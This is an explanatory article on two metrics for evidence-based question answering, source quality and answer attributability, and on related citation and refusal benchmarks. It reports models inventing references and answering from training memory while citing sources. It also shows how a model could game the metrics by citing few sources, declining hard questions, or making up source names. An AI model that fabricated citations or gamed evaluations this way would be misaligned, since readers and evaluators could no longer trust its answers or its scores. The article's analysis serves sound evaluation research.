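# Source quality and answer attributability: two measures of evidence-based question answering by language models

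## The task: answering from given sources with a citation after every sentence

In evidence-based question answering, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets a question and a set of short texts. It must answer from those texts alone and name one of them at the end of each sentence, so that a reader can check any sentence by opening a single text. Similar tools already help people ask questions about companies' sustainability reports and the reports of the UN climate panel. *Towards Faithful and Robust LLM Specialists for Evidence-Based Question-Answering* (Schimanski, Ni and colleagues, 2024) defines the task strictly and proposes two scores for it. Source quality measures whether the model cited the right texts, and answer attributability is the share of sentences that the cited texts support.

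An invented case shows what can go wrong. The question is why leaves turn yellow in autumn, and the model gets three sources:

- **(Okafor, 2015, p. 12):** As the days shorten, a tree stops replacing the chlorophyll in its leaves. The green fades, and yellow pigments that were in the leaf all summer become visible.
- **(Lindgren, 2018, p. 40):** The yellow of autumn birches comes from carotenoids, the pigments that also colour carrots.
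- **(Marsh, 2011, p. 7):** Late winter, before the buds open, is the best time to prune an apple tree.

A good answer uses the two passages on leaf colour and leaves the one on pruning alone:

> Leaves turn yellow because trees stop replacing their green chlorophyll as the days shorten, and yellow pigments become visible (Okafor, 2015, p. 12). In birches these pigments are carotenoids (Lindgren, 2018, p. 40).

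A bad one might run:

> Leaves turn yellow when their chlorophyll fades (Marsh, 2011, p. 7). Red leaves get their colour from anthocyanins, which the tree makes in autumn (Okafor, 2015, p. 12). A hard frost can end the display early.

Nothing in the bad answer is false, but a reader couldn't use its citations to check any of it. The sentence on chlorophyll cites a passage about pruning, the sentence on red leaves cites a passage that contains nothing about them, and the sentence on frost has no citation.

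### Why give a model its sources

Without sources to work from, a language model answers from parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stores in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* that training mostly consists of predicting the next word, with no separate check on whether the text is true. Models therefore sometimes hallucinate, producing distorted or invented facts with no credible source. They also invent references. In one early test that Li and colleagues report, ChatGPT gave correct or partly correct answers about half the time, but only 14% of the references it suggested existed.

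The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds passages relevant to the question and the model then writes its answer with those passages in its prompt. The original version searched a fixed index of Wikipedia, so it could not cite a page that did not exist. Searching before citing is now standard in commercial products, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), but those products can still produce web addresses from parametric knowledge.

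Models also do not always use the passages they are given. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact in the retrieved passages, such as a date, with a false one and asked the question again. A model that still gives the original fact must have learned it in training. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on the model. The four larger models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, still attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of these remembered claims.

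A cited passage should entail the statement it supports, which means that the passage alone is enough to establish the statement. Okafor's passage entails that the yellow pigments were in the leaf in July, but not that anthocyanins make leaves red, even though that is true. The passage doesn't have to be correct for entailment to hold, so a false passage can entail a false statement.

### The definition and the prompt

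Schimanski and colleagues start from a question $q$ and two sets of sources. The set $S_{rel}$ holds the relevant sources, which help to answer the question, and $S_{irr}$ holds the irrelevant ones. A prompt template $P$ merges the question and both sets into one text, and the model $M$ returns an answer $A$ of $n$ sentences, each paired with its citation:

$$A = M(P(q, S_{rel} \cup S_{irr})) = \{(a_1, s_1), (a_2, s_2), \ldots, (a_n, s_n)\}$$

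Here $a_i$ is a sentence and $s_i$ is what it cites. In the good answer about leaves, $n$ is 2, $s_1$ is Okafor and $s_2$ is Lindgren. The prompt does not show which set each source belongs to, so the model has to sort them. In the researchers' synthetic data, a prompt holds zero to three relevant sources and three to six irrelevant ones.

The definition also requires that each sentence be attributable to its source "rather than the model's parametric knowledge". Read literally, this concerns where the sentence came from, which entailment cannot establish. A model could recall a fact from training and then cite a passage that happens to contain it. The two scores would not reveal this, because they only test support.

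An answer may omit citations only when no source contains anything relevant to the question and the model says so. Schimanski and colleagues print some real replies to a prompt that asked how natural selection interacts with genetic drift and supplied no relevant sources. GPT-4 replied in one sentence that the sources did not address the question. Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from 2023, began "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" and gave a textbook explanation with references to page 67 of one work and page 28 of another. After further training on the researchers' filtered data, the same model declined to answer, as GPT-4 had.

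A biology student might well have preferred the textbook explanation. Schimanski and colleagues acknowledge that declining to answer "might be less helpful but certainly more faithful". They don't score helpfulness separately because they consider it hard to define and hard to separate from following the citation rules. Putting faithfulness first is sensible for a tool that reads company reports, since the user would learn nothing about the company from an answer based on general knowledge, but it is much less clearly right for a general-purpose assistant.

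The prompt lists each source as a name followed by its text, then gives the question. It instructs the model to use only the relevant sources and no outside knowledge. The answer should be one concise paragraph in which every sentence ends with a reference to a single source, in the form (author, year, page number). If no source addresses the question, the model should admit that it cannot answer.

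Limiting each sentence to one source makes it easy for readers to trace. It also simplifies the judging, because the automatic judges that Schimanski and colleagues use were trained on pairs of one claim and one piece of evidence. Checking a claim against several passages at once is harder, and the judges might do it badly.

The researchers used this one template throughout and did not polish its wording. They expect their findings to hold for other prompts but did not test this. *MPR-CiteG* (2026), a system for scientific questions, uses almost the same rules, split between two prompts. One requires the model to answer strictly from the documents it gets, and the other requires it to identify the most relevant supporting document for each sentence.

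### Three qualities, two scores

Schimanski and colleagues name three requirements for a good answer. Source quality means that the answer relies only on relevant sources; the bad answer about leaves fails here because it cites the passage on pruning. Format quality means that each sentence ends with a reference in the required form, which the sentence about frost lacks. Attributability means that the cited source entails the sentence, with nothing added or extrapolated; the sentence about red leaves does not meet this requirement.

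There are only two scores, because format is not scored separately. Attributability is a proportion of sentences, and a sentence with a missing or malformed reference counts as unsupported. This is practical because a simple program can find format errors by comparing each reference with the list of source names, and a reference that matches no source leaves no passage to check the sentence against. However, a low attributability score can mean either that the model made things up or that it formatted its references incorrectly.

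### Where the idea comes from

The notion of support behind attributability comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). The group, at Google Research, wanted a common way to judge whether generated text sticks to its sources, and called its test Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence *s* passes the test for a passage or set of passages *P* if an ordinary listener would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

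Their running example is about George Harrison of the Beatles. A Wikipedia paragraph gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out, November 1968. It doesn't give his age at the time, but a listener can work it out and will agree that, according to the paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out. A sentence giving his age as 25 therefore counts as attributable to the paragraph.

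"He was 25 years old" is harder, because on its own it could be about anybody. Rashkin and colleagues therefore apply the test to a full paraphrase of the sentence in its context, with the name and the album put back in. They also split the human rating into two stages. Raters first see the output and any conversation before it, with the source hidden, and answer whether they can interpret all of it. Only raters who can interpret it all then see the source and answer whether it fully supports the output. Hiding the source turned out to be crucial, because people who can see the passage tend to fill in a missing name and overlook that the sentence is unclear.

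Five raters judged each output, and the test separated systems that ought to differ. On one set of conversational questions, a small model that could read the relevant document passed in 87.9% of the cases that raters could interpret, while a version of it without the document passed in 25.2%. But passing does not mean that an output is well written. On news articles, a program that copies sentences from the article passed in 99.4% of interpretable cases, while the highlights that journalists wrote passed in only 54.1%.

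Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the truth and trustworthiness of the source out of their test. They called this "source quality" and suggested that other measures could assess it. Unfortunately, the 2024 scheme uses the same term only for whether a cited text is relevant to the question, so a relevant text by an unreliable author counts as much as one from an encyclopedia.

*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) introduces a task based on the AIS test. The system gets a question and returns a short answer with a pointer to one Wikipedia paragraph that should support it. For a question about the order of the Marvel series on Netflix, the answer would be a list of titles, and the paragraph would give their dates. Raters answer the two AIS questions about each answer and its paragraph, and the majority decides.

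The system may search first and answer from what it finds, or answer from parametric knowledge and look for a supporting paragraph afterwards. Bohnet and colleagues tried both approaches. On 1,000 questions, raters judged 65.5% of the answers from the best search-first system attributable, against 55.6% for the best system that answered first. Yet the system that answered first matched the expected answer more often, in 49.5% of cases against 41.1%. Since the more accurate system can be the less attributable one, there is good reason to measure attributability separately.

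Evidence-based question answering is stricter than this in several ways. Each sentence of the answer must be supported by its own source, rather than one pointer covering the whole answer. The model receives the sources with the question, so it cannot search afterwards for one that agrees with its answer. The sources include irrelevant passages, and if none are relevant, the model must decline to answer. Schimanski and colleagues compare this task with the more general one in the survey by Li and colleagues, where each statement may cite several passages and debatable or subjective statements need no citation.

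The rule of one source per sentence also excludes some good sentences. Rashkin and colleagues discuss the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* films run for 558 minutes in total, based on a passage that gives 178, 179 and 201 minutes for the three parts. If the three running times were in three different passages, the passages together would still support the total, and AIS allows for that. But the model could cite only one of them, and none entails the total on its own. Any answer that compares or combines sources has the same problem, and comparing sources is a large part of what people want from a research tool.

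### Other ways of citing

By early 2025 the idea had many variants. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers in which language models generate text with references to evidence, including 95 on question answering. In 25 papers the model has to name its sources from parametric knowledge, and in 126 it uses outside evidence. Of these 126, 58% retrieve the evidence before the model writes, 20% take it as given in the prompt, 18% search for it after the answer is written, and 4% let the model search while it is writing. The task of Schimanski and colleagues in its pure form belongs with the 20%, since someone else has already chosen the sources. When a search component chooses them, as in the tools for sustainability and climate reports, the task belongs with the 58%.

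Its citations are of the most common type, placed in the running text directly after the claim, as in 62% of the surveyed papers. Its limit of one source is less common, since 31% of the papers have a single citation per claim and 64% allow several. Schreieder and colleagues mention a study by Ding and colleagues (2025) in which citations raised people's trust in an answer but a second citation did not raise it further. This finding offers some support for the stricter rule, but it concerns how answers look to readers and doesn't address the film example, where one source is not enough.

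Terminology in the field varies so much that the survey's main search missed the 2024 paper. Schreieder and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for "citation", "attribution" or "quote", but the abstract by Schimanski and colleagues uses "citing" and "attributability". A second search, with terms such as "evidence-based", found the paper and four others. Schreieder and colleagues listed all five as relevant but left them out of the main collection because they would not have changed the classification.

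More recent work has moved towards finer citations. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) required models to cite both a document and the exact words in it that support the claim. Quoting the right words proved much harder than citing the right document. With only a prompt to guide it, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 58 out of 100 on biomedical questions for citing the right documents and 6 for quoting the right words. Evidence-based question answering requires only the name of the source. This makes little difference when sources are short, and those in the synthetic training data of Schimanski and colleagues average about 112 words. If the source were a long report, a reader would still have to do a lot of searching to find the supporting passage.

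Schreieder and colleagues distinguish attribution, whether evidence supports the text, from citation, whether the model cited the right evidence according to labels supplied by people or the makers of a dataset. Answer attributability is a measure of attribution, and source quality is a measure of citation. In their guidelines, they also recommend that researchers always evaluate correctness, which neither score measures.

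## Source quality: did the answer cite the right sources?

Source quality is a mark of 1 or 0 for a whole answer. It depends only on which sources the answer cites, a set that Schimanski and colleagues call $S_{cite}$:

$$SQ^{A} = \begin{cases} 1, & \text{if } |S_{cite}| > 0 \text{ and } s_i \notin S_{irr} \text{ for every } s_i \in S_{cite} \\ 1, & \text{if } |S_{cite}| = 0 \text{ and } |S_{rel}| = 0 \\ 0, & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

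The vertical bars count the members of a set. An answer gets 1 if it cites at least one source and none of its citations is irrelevant. It also gets 1 if it cites nothing and the prompt contained nothing relevant. Every other answer gets 0. The sources on autumn leaves can illustrate all the cases, with Okafor and Lindgren as relevant sources and Marsh, on pruning, as the irrelevant one:

| Relevant sources in the prompt | Sources the answer cites | Source quality |
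|---|---|---|
| Okafor, Lindgren | Okafor, Lindgren | 1 |
| Okafor, Lindgren | Okafor | 1 |
| Okafor, Lindgren | Okafor, Marsh | 0 |
| Okafor, Lindgren | Marsh | 0 |
| Okafor, Lindgren | none | 0 |
| none | none | 1 |
| none | Marsh | 0 |

The paper calls this the source quality "of a sentence", which must be a slip, because $S_{cite}$ collects the citations of the whole answer. If one sentence out of four cites Marsh, scoring each sentence separately would give an average of 0.75, but the formula gives the whole answer 0. A model's result on a test set is the percentage of its answers that get 1.

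A program can compute the score from the list of citations without using the text of the answer, so putting a citation in the wrong place doesn't change the score. If someone swapped the two citations in the good answer about leaves, neither passage would support its sentence any more, but source quality would still be 1.

### Where the relevance labels come from

The program needs a list of which sources are relevant to each question. The synthetic data provides this without extra labeling, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote three short passages for each question, and these count as relevant. The irrelevant sources in a prompt are picked at random from passages the models wrote for other topics, so a question about dark matter might come with passages on anthropology and corporate finance.

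For a more realistic test, Schimanski and colleagues used a dataset that Liu, Zhang and Liang made in 2023 to evaluate generative search engines such as Bing Chat and Perplexity. Annotators had marked the text in each web source that was relevant to the question. Schimanski and colleagues reviewed 600 question-source pairs by hand, removed vague questions, such as "Deep web?", and duplicate or unhelpful sources, and kept 276 pairs covering 106 questions. However, people labelled only the relevant sources in this set. The irrelevant ones are again random passages that belong to other questions.

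Two further test sets come from working systems. ChatReport answers eleven fixed questions about a company's sustainability report, and ClimateQA uses international reports on climate and biodiversity to answer questions. The researchers scored both test sets on attributability alone, because a search within such a narrow collection returns passages that nearly all have some bearing on the question, which makes them hard to label as simply relevant or irrelevant. In one of their examples, the question is how resilient a company's strategy is under different climate scenarios, and a retrieved passage lists where the company describes its processes for identifying and managing climate risks. The passage doesn't answer the question, but someone judging the company's resilience might well want it.

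That was a reasonable decision, but it means source quality can be scored only where the researchers mixed in the irrelevant sources themselves, not for the systems that people actually use. Annotators could grade retrieved passages for usefulness, but someone would then have to decide how useless a passage must be before an answer loses the whole mark for citing it.

Even random passages might occasionally be relevant. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a small check of this in another setting, where researchers had added documents to search collections on the assumption that they were irrelevant to the test questions. They took 100 of these documents from five collections and paired half with a random question and half with the question that a keyword search ranked as the closest match. The language model Claude judged none of the 100 relevant. No person checked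 Claude's judgements, and the result is still compatible with up to about 3% of such documents being relevant, but it seems fairly safe to label random passages as irrelevant when the material is varied.

The relevance labels in the synthetic data may be less reliable. Its topics come from finance, sustainability, physics, and the social and natural sciences, and some of them could be closely related. A passage written for one finance topic might help answer a question about another but would still count as irrelevant. Schimanski and colleagues' hand checks of this data covered whether sources support sentences, not whether the relevance labels are right.

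### Random distractors and near misses

On the 106 search-engine questions, GPT-4 had a source quality of 99.06%, meaning only one answer failed. GPT-3.5 reached 96.23%, and the open models Llama-2-13b-chat and Zephyr-7b-β reached 69.80% and 66.98%. Schimanski and colleagues attribute the high scores to the variety of the questions, which makes it easy to tell which sources belong to which question. The 539 synthetic test questions, all on scientific subjects, were harder. GPT-4 scored 62.71%, GPT-3.5 53.25%, Llama 49.91% and Zephyr 36.92%. Because GPT-4, a model from 2023, already scores nearly 100% on the search-engine questions, they can't show whether newer models are better.

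A real search component returns passages that resemble the question, so even the irrelevant ones are on related subjects. Elganayni and Saleh (2026), in *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, describe a question about disclosure under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights (the right to a fair trial). Eight of the ten passages retrieved were about the media and Article 10 (freedom of expression). The search returned them because they shared keywords with the question. The model then presented the wrong legal doctrine. In a test with random distractors, it would only have had to ignore passages on unrelated subjects.

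Experiments on answer accuracy gave similar results. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) repeats an earlier study in which researchers gave Llama 2 and another open model, MPT, a document containing the answer along with other documents. Documents that were on the topic but lacked the answer lowered accuracy wherever the useful document was placed, and a single one was enough to lower it sharply. Random documents did not lower accuracy when the useful document was close to the question, and even raised it somewhat, but they lowered Llama 2's accuracy when the useful document was further away. These experiments measured correct answers rather than correct citations, but a model misled by a document that lacks the answer will probably cite that document too.

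The number of documents also matters. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) tested GPT-4o with misleading documents, written, for example, by negating or contradicting the document with the answer. GPT-4o identified how a misleading document related to the correct one almost without error when it saw only those two, but its accuracy fell significantly when it saw five documents together. The prompts of Schimanski and colleagues contain about six sources on average, so they also test whether a model can sort through several documents at once, but with easier material.

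The obvious improvement is to choose irrelevant sources that look relevant. *MUDDLE* (2026) does this in a test of document understanding, and separates topical look-alikes from random noise so that researchers can measure the effect of each. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) built unanswerable training questions from documents that closely resembled the ones containing the answer. However, the more closely an irrelevant source matches the question, the more debatable its label becomes, and at some point the test has the same problem that ruled out labels for ChatReport.

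### All or nothing

An answer loses the whole mark if it cites even one irrelevant source, however many relevant ones it cites. This rule is defensible for a short answer that somebody will rely on, but it makes every additional citation a risk. If each source a model cites has a 10% chance of being irrelevant, an answer with one source gets the mark 90% of the time, and an answer with three sources gets it only 73% of the time ($0.9^3$).

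An answer needs only one relevant citation, so one that draws on Okafor alone gets the same mark as one that also uses Lindgren. In the synthetic data, this means the measure can miss important omissions. The prompt used to generate the relevant passages called for texts that each address only part of the question and overlap little, so an answer that uses one of three such passages will usually leave out much of what the sources offer.

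So the safest way to get a high score is to cite few sources. When Schimanski and colleagues removed the answers with a source quality of 0 from their training data, the average number of different sources per answer fell from 1.93 to 1.65. Some of that fall must come from removing irrelevant citations, as intended. The remaining answers may also have used fewer of the relevant sources, but we cannot tell from these figures, and source quality does not measure it.

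### Counting the sources that an answer misses

Other researchers compare an answer's citations with a gold list, a list of the sources that an ideal answer would cite. Precision is the share of the cited sources that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the answer cites. F1 combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low. With the relevant sources as the gold list,

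$$P = \frac{|S_{cite} \cap S_{rel}|}{|S_{cite}|}, \qquad R = \frac{|S_{cite} \cap S_{rel}|}{|S_{rel}|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

(Citation precision, despite its similar name, counts the citations that help to support their statements, whether or not anyone listed them beforehand.) For a question with three relevant sources, F1 and source quality can rank two answers in opposite orders:

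| Sources the answer cites | Precision | Recall | F1 | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one relevant | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| three relevant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| three relevant, one irrelevant | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0 |

An answer with one stray citation can be better or worse than one that ignores two thirds of the evidence, depending on the reader. A reader who checks every citation will soon discard the stray one but has no way to notice what is missing.

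Models often fail to cite relevant documents. Yeginbergen and colleagues computed document F1, which compares the set of documents an answer cites with the gold documents. With a prompt alone, the small open models Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B scored 34 and 18 out of 100 on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions with fewer than two documents each on average. Forcing the models to produce well-formed citations improved coverage, but most answers still cited only a few of the relevant documents. An answer that cited two of five relevant documents and nothing else would have a document F1 of 57 but a source quality of 1.

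Position in the prompt is part of the reason. Each biomedical question came with five documents, and 81.8% of the citations went to the first two, compared with the 40% expected from an even spread. *Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) found no such preference when models cited passages from one long document. Except in summaries of government reports, the citations mostly followed the evidence that annotators had marked, wherever it was in the document. Buchmann and colleagues suggest that a model given several separate documents may expect the most relevant to come first. If so, a test should shuffle its sources, because a model could otherwise score well by relying on their order.

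Answers to yes/no questions had the lowest citation rates in Yeginbergen and colleagues' data. The models tended to open with a bare yes or no and cite a source only a sentence or two later, if at all. An answer without any citations gets a source quality score of 0 whenever relevant sources were available.

Buchmann and colleagues also found missing evidence when they read the 50 GPT-3.5 answers with the weakest support on each of two datasets. On questions about scientific papers, 46 of the 50 answers had insufficient evidence, although they were often correct. On a dataset for checking claims from Wikipedia, 39 of the 50 answers were correct but had insufficient evidence. Many of these items involve several facts, and the model cited only part of the evidence needed.

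Gold lists have their own weaknesses, as the legal study by Elganayni and Saleh shows. They used 1,116 questions on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, with expert answers that cite particular paragraphs of judgments. Exact-match F1, which gives credit only for citing those exact paragraphs, was 8.9 out of 100 for the open model Mistral-7B and 9.9 for Llama-3-8B. Yet about three quarters of the sentences with citations were entailed by the passages they cited, so the models were mostly citing passages that supported what they wrote, but not the ones the experts had chosen.

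The search partly explains the low F1 scores. Among the 50 best matches for a question, the experts' paragraphs had an average rank of 37, and the models received only ten passages. Elganayni and Saleh trained a small program to reorder the passages, which brought the average rank to between 11 and 12, but exact-match F1 rose only slightly, to 9.4 and 10.3. Exact matching also counts a citation as wrong if it points to a different paragraph that makes the same point. A looser measure, which accepts any citation that entails the experts' passage, gave 55 for Mistral and 50 for Llama before the reordering. A low F1 can therefore reflect a poor search, a poor choice by the model or an incomplete list. Source quality avoids the first problem because it considers only sources in the prompt.

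Buchmann and colleagues use gold lists only for tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether a contract contains a given obligation. They find the method too rigid for free-form answers, since a model may give a different answer from the expected one and support it with suitable evidence that nobody marked. Recall can also understate source quality when several sources contain the same fact. If three passages all give the year of a treaty, citing one is enough, but the answer's recall is only one third.

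The passages in Schimanski and colleagues' synthetic data are meant not to overlap, so redundancy rarely justifies leaving out a relevant one. The data also includes the labels needed to compute recall. Reporting recall next to source quality would therefore need no further annotation, and it would show which models score well by citing as few sources as possible.

### Invented source names

The first line of the formula requires only that no cited source be irrelevant. A source name that the model made up doesn't violate this requirement, because it is neither relevant nor irrelevant. Schimanski and colleagues print an answer in which Zephyr probably made up a name. Asked who the top-ranked female tennis player was, Zephyr gave the correct player but cited "Williams, 2022, p.8" instead of the right source, which had the unhelpful name "Online2602022, 2019, p.8".

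If the invented name Williams counts as a citation, Zephyr's answer gets 1, because it has a citation and Williams is not in $S_{irr}$. But under the task definition, $S_{cite}$ contains only sources from $S_{rel}$ and $S_{irr}$. If the program drops Williams for this reason, the answer gets 0, because it has no citations although a relevant source was available.

The outcome is worse when the prompt contains no relevant source, because an answer that cites only invented names then gets 1 whether or not the names count as citations. If they count, none of them is treated as irrelevant. If they don't, the answer has no citations, which is correct when there is nothing to cite. A model could write an essay from parametric knowledge, make up all its references and receive full marks for source quality. The essay should get a low attributability score, since its references match no source, but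 only if the program treats it as having citations, because answers without citations get no attributability score.

To fix this, the program should keep every name the answer cites, whether or not the source exists, and the first line should require each one to be in $S_{rel}$. Scores would not change for answers that cite only real sources from the prompt, and any answer with an invented source would get 0.

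### When no source is relevant

A model that gets only irrelevant sources should decline to answer. Song and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on three standard question-answering datasets and ran it on about 70,000 combinations of questions and documents. Of roughly 41,000 faulty responses, there were 13,067 in which the model answered a question that the documents could not answer, and 8,786 in which it declined a question that they could.

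Source quality treats these errors alike. A model that declines to answer scores 1 if no source is relevant and 0 if any source is. The average score of a model that always declines is therefore the share of prompts with no relevant sources. If prompts with zero, one, two and three relevant sources are equally common in the synthetic test set, that share is 25%, and Zephyr's 36.92% is not far above it. The rule can also be harsh, because each relevant passage only partially addresses its question. A model given one such passage might reasonably judge that it cannot answer, and it would score 0.

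More seriously, the formula checks whether citations are absent, but not whether the model has admitted it cannot answer. If Llama-2-13b-chat had given its textbook explanation of natural selection without references, its source quality would have been 1, the same as GPT-4's for declining to answer. Attributability would not have applied, so neither score would have shown that the answer broke the main rule of the task. Buchmann and colleagues avoid this problem by searching each response for phrases that signal a refusal. Their rule for evidence is otherwise much the same. If annotators marked no evidence for a question, a response gets 1 for citing none and 0 for citing any.

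Because attributability leaves out refusals, a model can also raise its score by declining hard questions. Imagine 100 questions that all have relevant sources. On 50 easy ones, the cited sources support 90% of a model's sentences, and on 50 hard ones they support 30%. If the model answers everything, its average attributability is 60%. If it declines the hard questions, its attributability rises to 90%, although it has become less useful and no more accurate. Source quality would penalize these refusals, since each scores 0. But attributability is the only score for ChatReport and ClimateQA, so a model isn't penalized there for declining too often.

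Buchmann and colleagues also leave refusals out of attributability and saw the same danger in doing so, so they added a separate F1 score for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When GPT-4 cited directly from the document, it scored 71 on questions about scientific papers and 57 on questions people typed into a search engine.

Song and colleagues built refusals into a combined measure, Trust-Score. They call a question answerable if the documents entail at least one of the claims in the expected answer. They then compute one F1 for refusals, where precision is the share of refusals that were right and recall the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused, and a matching F1 for answers. The refusal score is the average of the two:

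$$F1_{GR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(F1_{ref} + F1_{ans})$$

Trust-Score averages this figure with a score for correctness and a score for citations.

Because the refusal score averages the F1 for refusals and the F1 for answers, a model that refuses every question or answers every question cannot score above 50 out of 100. Its exact score depends on how many questions can be answered from the documents. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, 793 of the 1,000 questions were unanswerable. A model that refuses them all has a precision of 0.793 and a recall of 1 for refusals, which gives an F1 of 0.885. Its F1 for answers is 0, so its refusal score is 44.2. A model that answers them all scores 17.2. On ASQA, where 338 of 948 questions were unanswerable, refusing everything scores 26.3 and answering everything scores 39.2. A score of 44 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing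 how many of the questions were answerable.

Llama-3-8b got a high citation score because it answered very few questions. With two worked examples in its prompt, it answered only 14 of the 948 ASQA questions (1.48%). Its citation score was 86.5, compared with 66.1 for a version trained to cite, which answered nearly every question. But its refusal score of 28.6 and correctness score of 3.0 lowered its Trust-Score to 39.4, below the other version's 56.7. When Song and colleagues trained the same model with examples of correct refusals, it answered 56% of the questions, and its refusal score rose to 65.5.

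Larger and newer models still have this problem. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE*, measured refusal scores on ASQA of 61.5 for GPT-5.5 and 64.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both slightly below the score of the small model that Song and colleagues had trained two years earlier. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, GPT-5.5 scored 54.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.5, while a model that refused every question would score 40.7.

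Yan and colleagues then had a separate 9-billion-parameter model identify which documents support which possible statements before the larger model wrote anything. If it found no support, the system declined to answer. This raised the refusal score on ExpertQA to 71.7 with either of the larger models, but lowered the correctness score from 46.7 to 32.9 with GPT-5.5 and from 47.7 to 36.7 with Claude. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because Song and colleagues found that their correctness score favours models that answer everything. But the smaller model also failed to preserve the supporting evidence in about 15% of cases, so the drop is probably partly real.

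## Answer attributability: is each sentence supported by what it cites?

Source quality depends only on which names an answer cites. Answer attributability also depends on the text, because a judge has to compare each sentence with the source named after it. Schimanski and colleagues sort the sentences of an answer $A$ into three sets. $A_{en}$ holds the sentences that their cited source entails, $A_{un}$ holds those that cite a source correctly but go beyond it or conflict with it, and $A_{format}$ holds those with a missing or malformed reference. The score is the share of entailed sentences:

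$$Attr^{A} = 1 - \frac{|A_{un}| + |A_{format}|}{|A|} = \frac{|A_{en}|}{|A|}$$

### From an answer to a score

The language-processing program spaCy first splits the answer into sentences. References can make this difficult because they contain full stops. If spaCy took the one in "(Okafor, 2015, p. 12)" for the end of a sentence, it would split a correct sentence into two fragments, each counted as a format error because neither has a complete reference. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had a similar problem with medical answers whose citations contained whole quotations. They removed the citations before splitting the text and recorded where each one had been. They also dropped sentences that made no medical claim, whereas attributability counts every sentence.

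Next, a program checks format quality by comparing each reference with the source names in the prompt. A sentence that fails this check counts as unsupported, even if a source contains the same statement.

Zephyr's answer about the top-ranked tennis player has an attributability of 0 because no sentence is supported by what it cites. The first sentence has no reference. The second mentions the correct source in passing but cites Williams, a reference that is probably invented, and the last cites Williams again, after the full stop. A patient reader could still work out the intended source.

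Sentences with a valid reference go to two support judges. (A support judge is a person or model that decides whether a cited source supports a sentence.) Both are versions of the language model Flan-T5, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 11 billion. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, trained them on examples from question answering, fact-checking, summarization and tests of entailment. The judges choose between three labels:

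- **Attributable:** the source fully supports the statement.
- **Extrapolatory:** the source doesn't contain enough information. An article with the average US petrol price, for example, can't confirm a figure for California.
- **Contradictory:** the source conflicts with the statement. In one of Yue and colleagues' examples, the answer puts German unemployment in 2020 at 4.31% and the source puts it at 3.81%.

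A sentence counts as supported only if both judges choose "attributable". The program then scores the answer by dividing the number of supported sentences by the total number of sentences. Answers in the synthetic training data average about four sentences, so one sentence typically changes an answer's score by about 25 percentage points.

The judges assess each sentence separately, which can make it unclear what a pronoun refers to. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, give the example "It establishes the concept of inertia", where "it" is Newton's first law. Rashkin and colleagues' raters judged such sentences with the pronoun replaced by the name. Schimanski and colleagues describe no such step, so a judge that can't tell what "it" refers to might reject a supported sentence, or guess and accept an unsupported one.

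### Two judges, one citation

Schimanski and colleagues require both judges to agree because they consider a false pass more harmful than a false alarm when measuring faithfulness. That seems right, since a false pass presents an unsupported statement as a checked one, while a false alarm makes a model look somewhat worse than it is. The smaller judge also leans towards false passes. On 600 examples from generative search engines, it wrongly passed 27.3% and wrongly rejected 6.5% (*Document Attribution*, 2025).

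Suppose each judge wrongly passes 20% of unsupported sentences and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones. If their errors were independent, requiring both to pass a sentence would let through only 4% of the unsupported sentences ($0.2^2$) but reject 19% of the supported ones ($1 - 0.9^2$). The actual benefit is probably smaller, because the judges are two sizes of the same model with the same training and are likely to make many of the same mistakes. The combined score can never be higher than either judge's own score, but it can still be too high if both pass the same unsupported sentences.

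The rule of one source per sentence also comes partly from the judges. Yue and colleagues treated one statement with one reference as the basic unit. When a sentence from Bing had two references, they made a separate example for each. This works if each reference supports the sentence by itself, but not if the sentence needs both.

Sentences that combine sources therefore lower the score. If an answer gave the lengths of the three *Lord of the Rings* films in separate sentences, each citing its own source, adding a sentence with their total would lower its score from 100% to 75%. Buchmann and colleagues compute the same kind of proportion but let the judge consider all the evidence cited for a statement together.

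Answers without citations get no attributability score, because a model with no relevant source should decline to answer, and a score of 0 would penalize it for doing so. Attributability is based on citation recall, a 2023 measure by Gao and colleagues that has no such exception.

Because of this exception, a five-sentence answer without citations doesn't affect a model's average, but the same answer with one correct citation counts as 20%, which lowers the average of any model that usually does better. Yet the answer with a citation is clearly better. The source quality score makes up for this when a relevant source was available, because the uncited answer gets 0, but ChatReport and ClimateQA have no source quality score.

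### A worked example

Suppose that a prompt contains four sources, of which A and B are relevant and C and D are not. The model writes four sentences:

| Sentence | Source cited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | supported |
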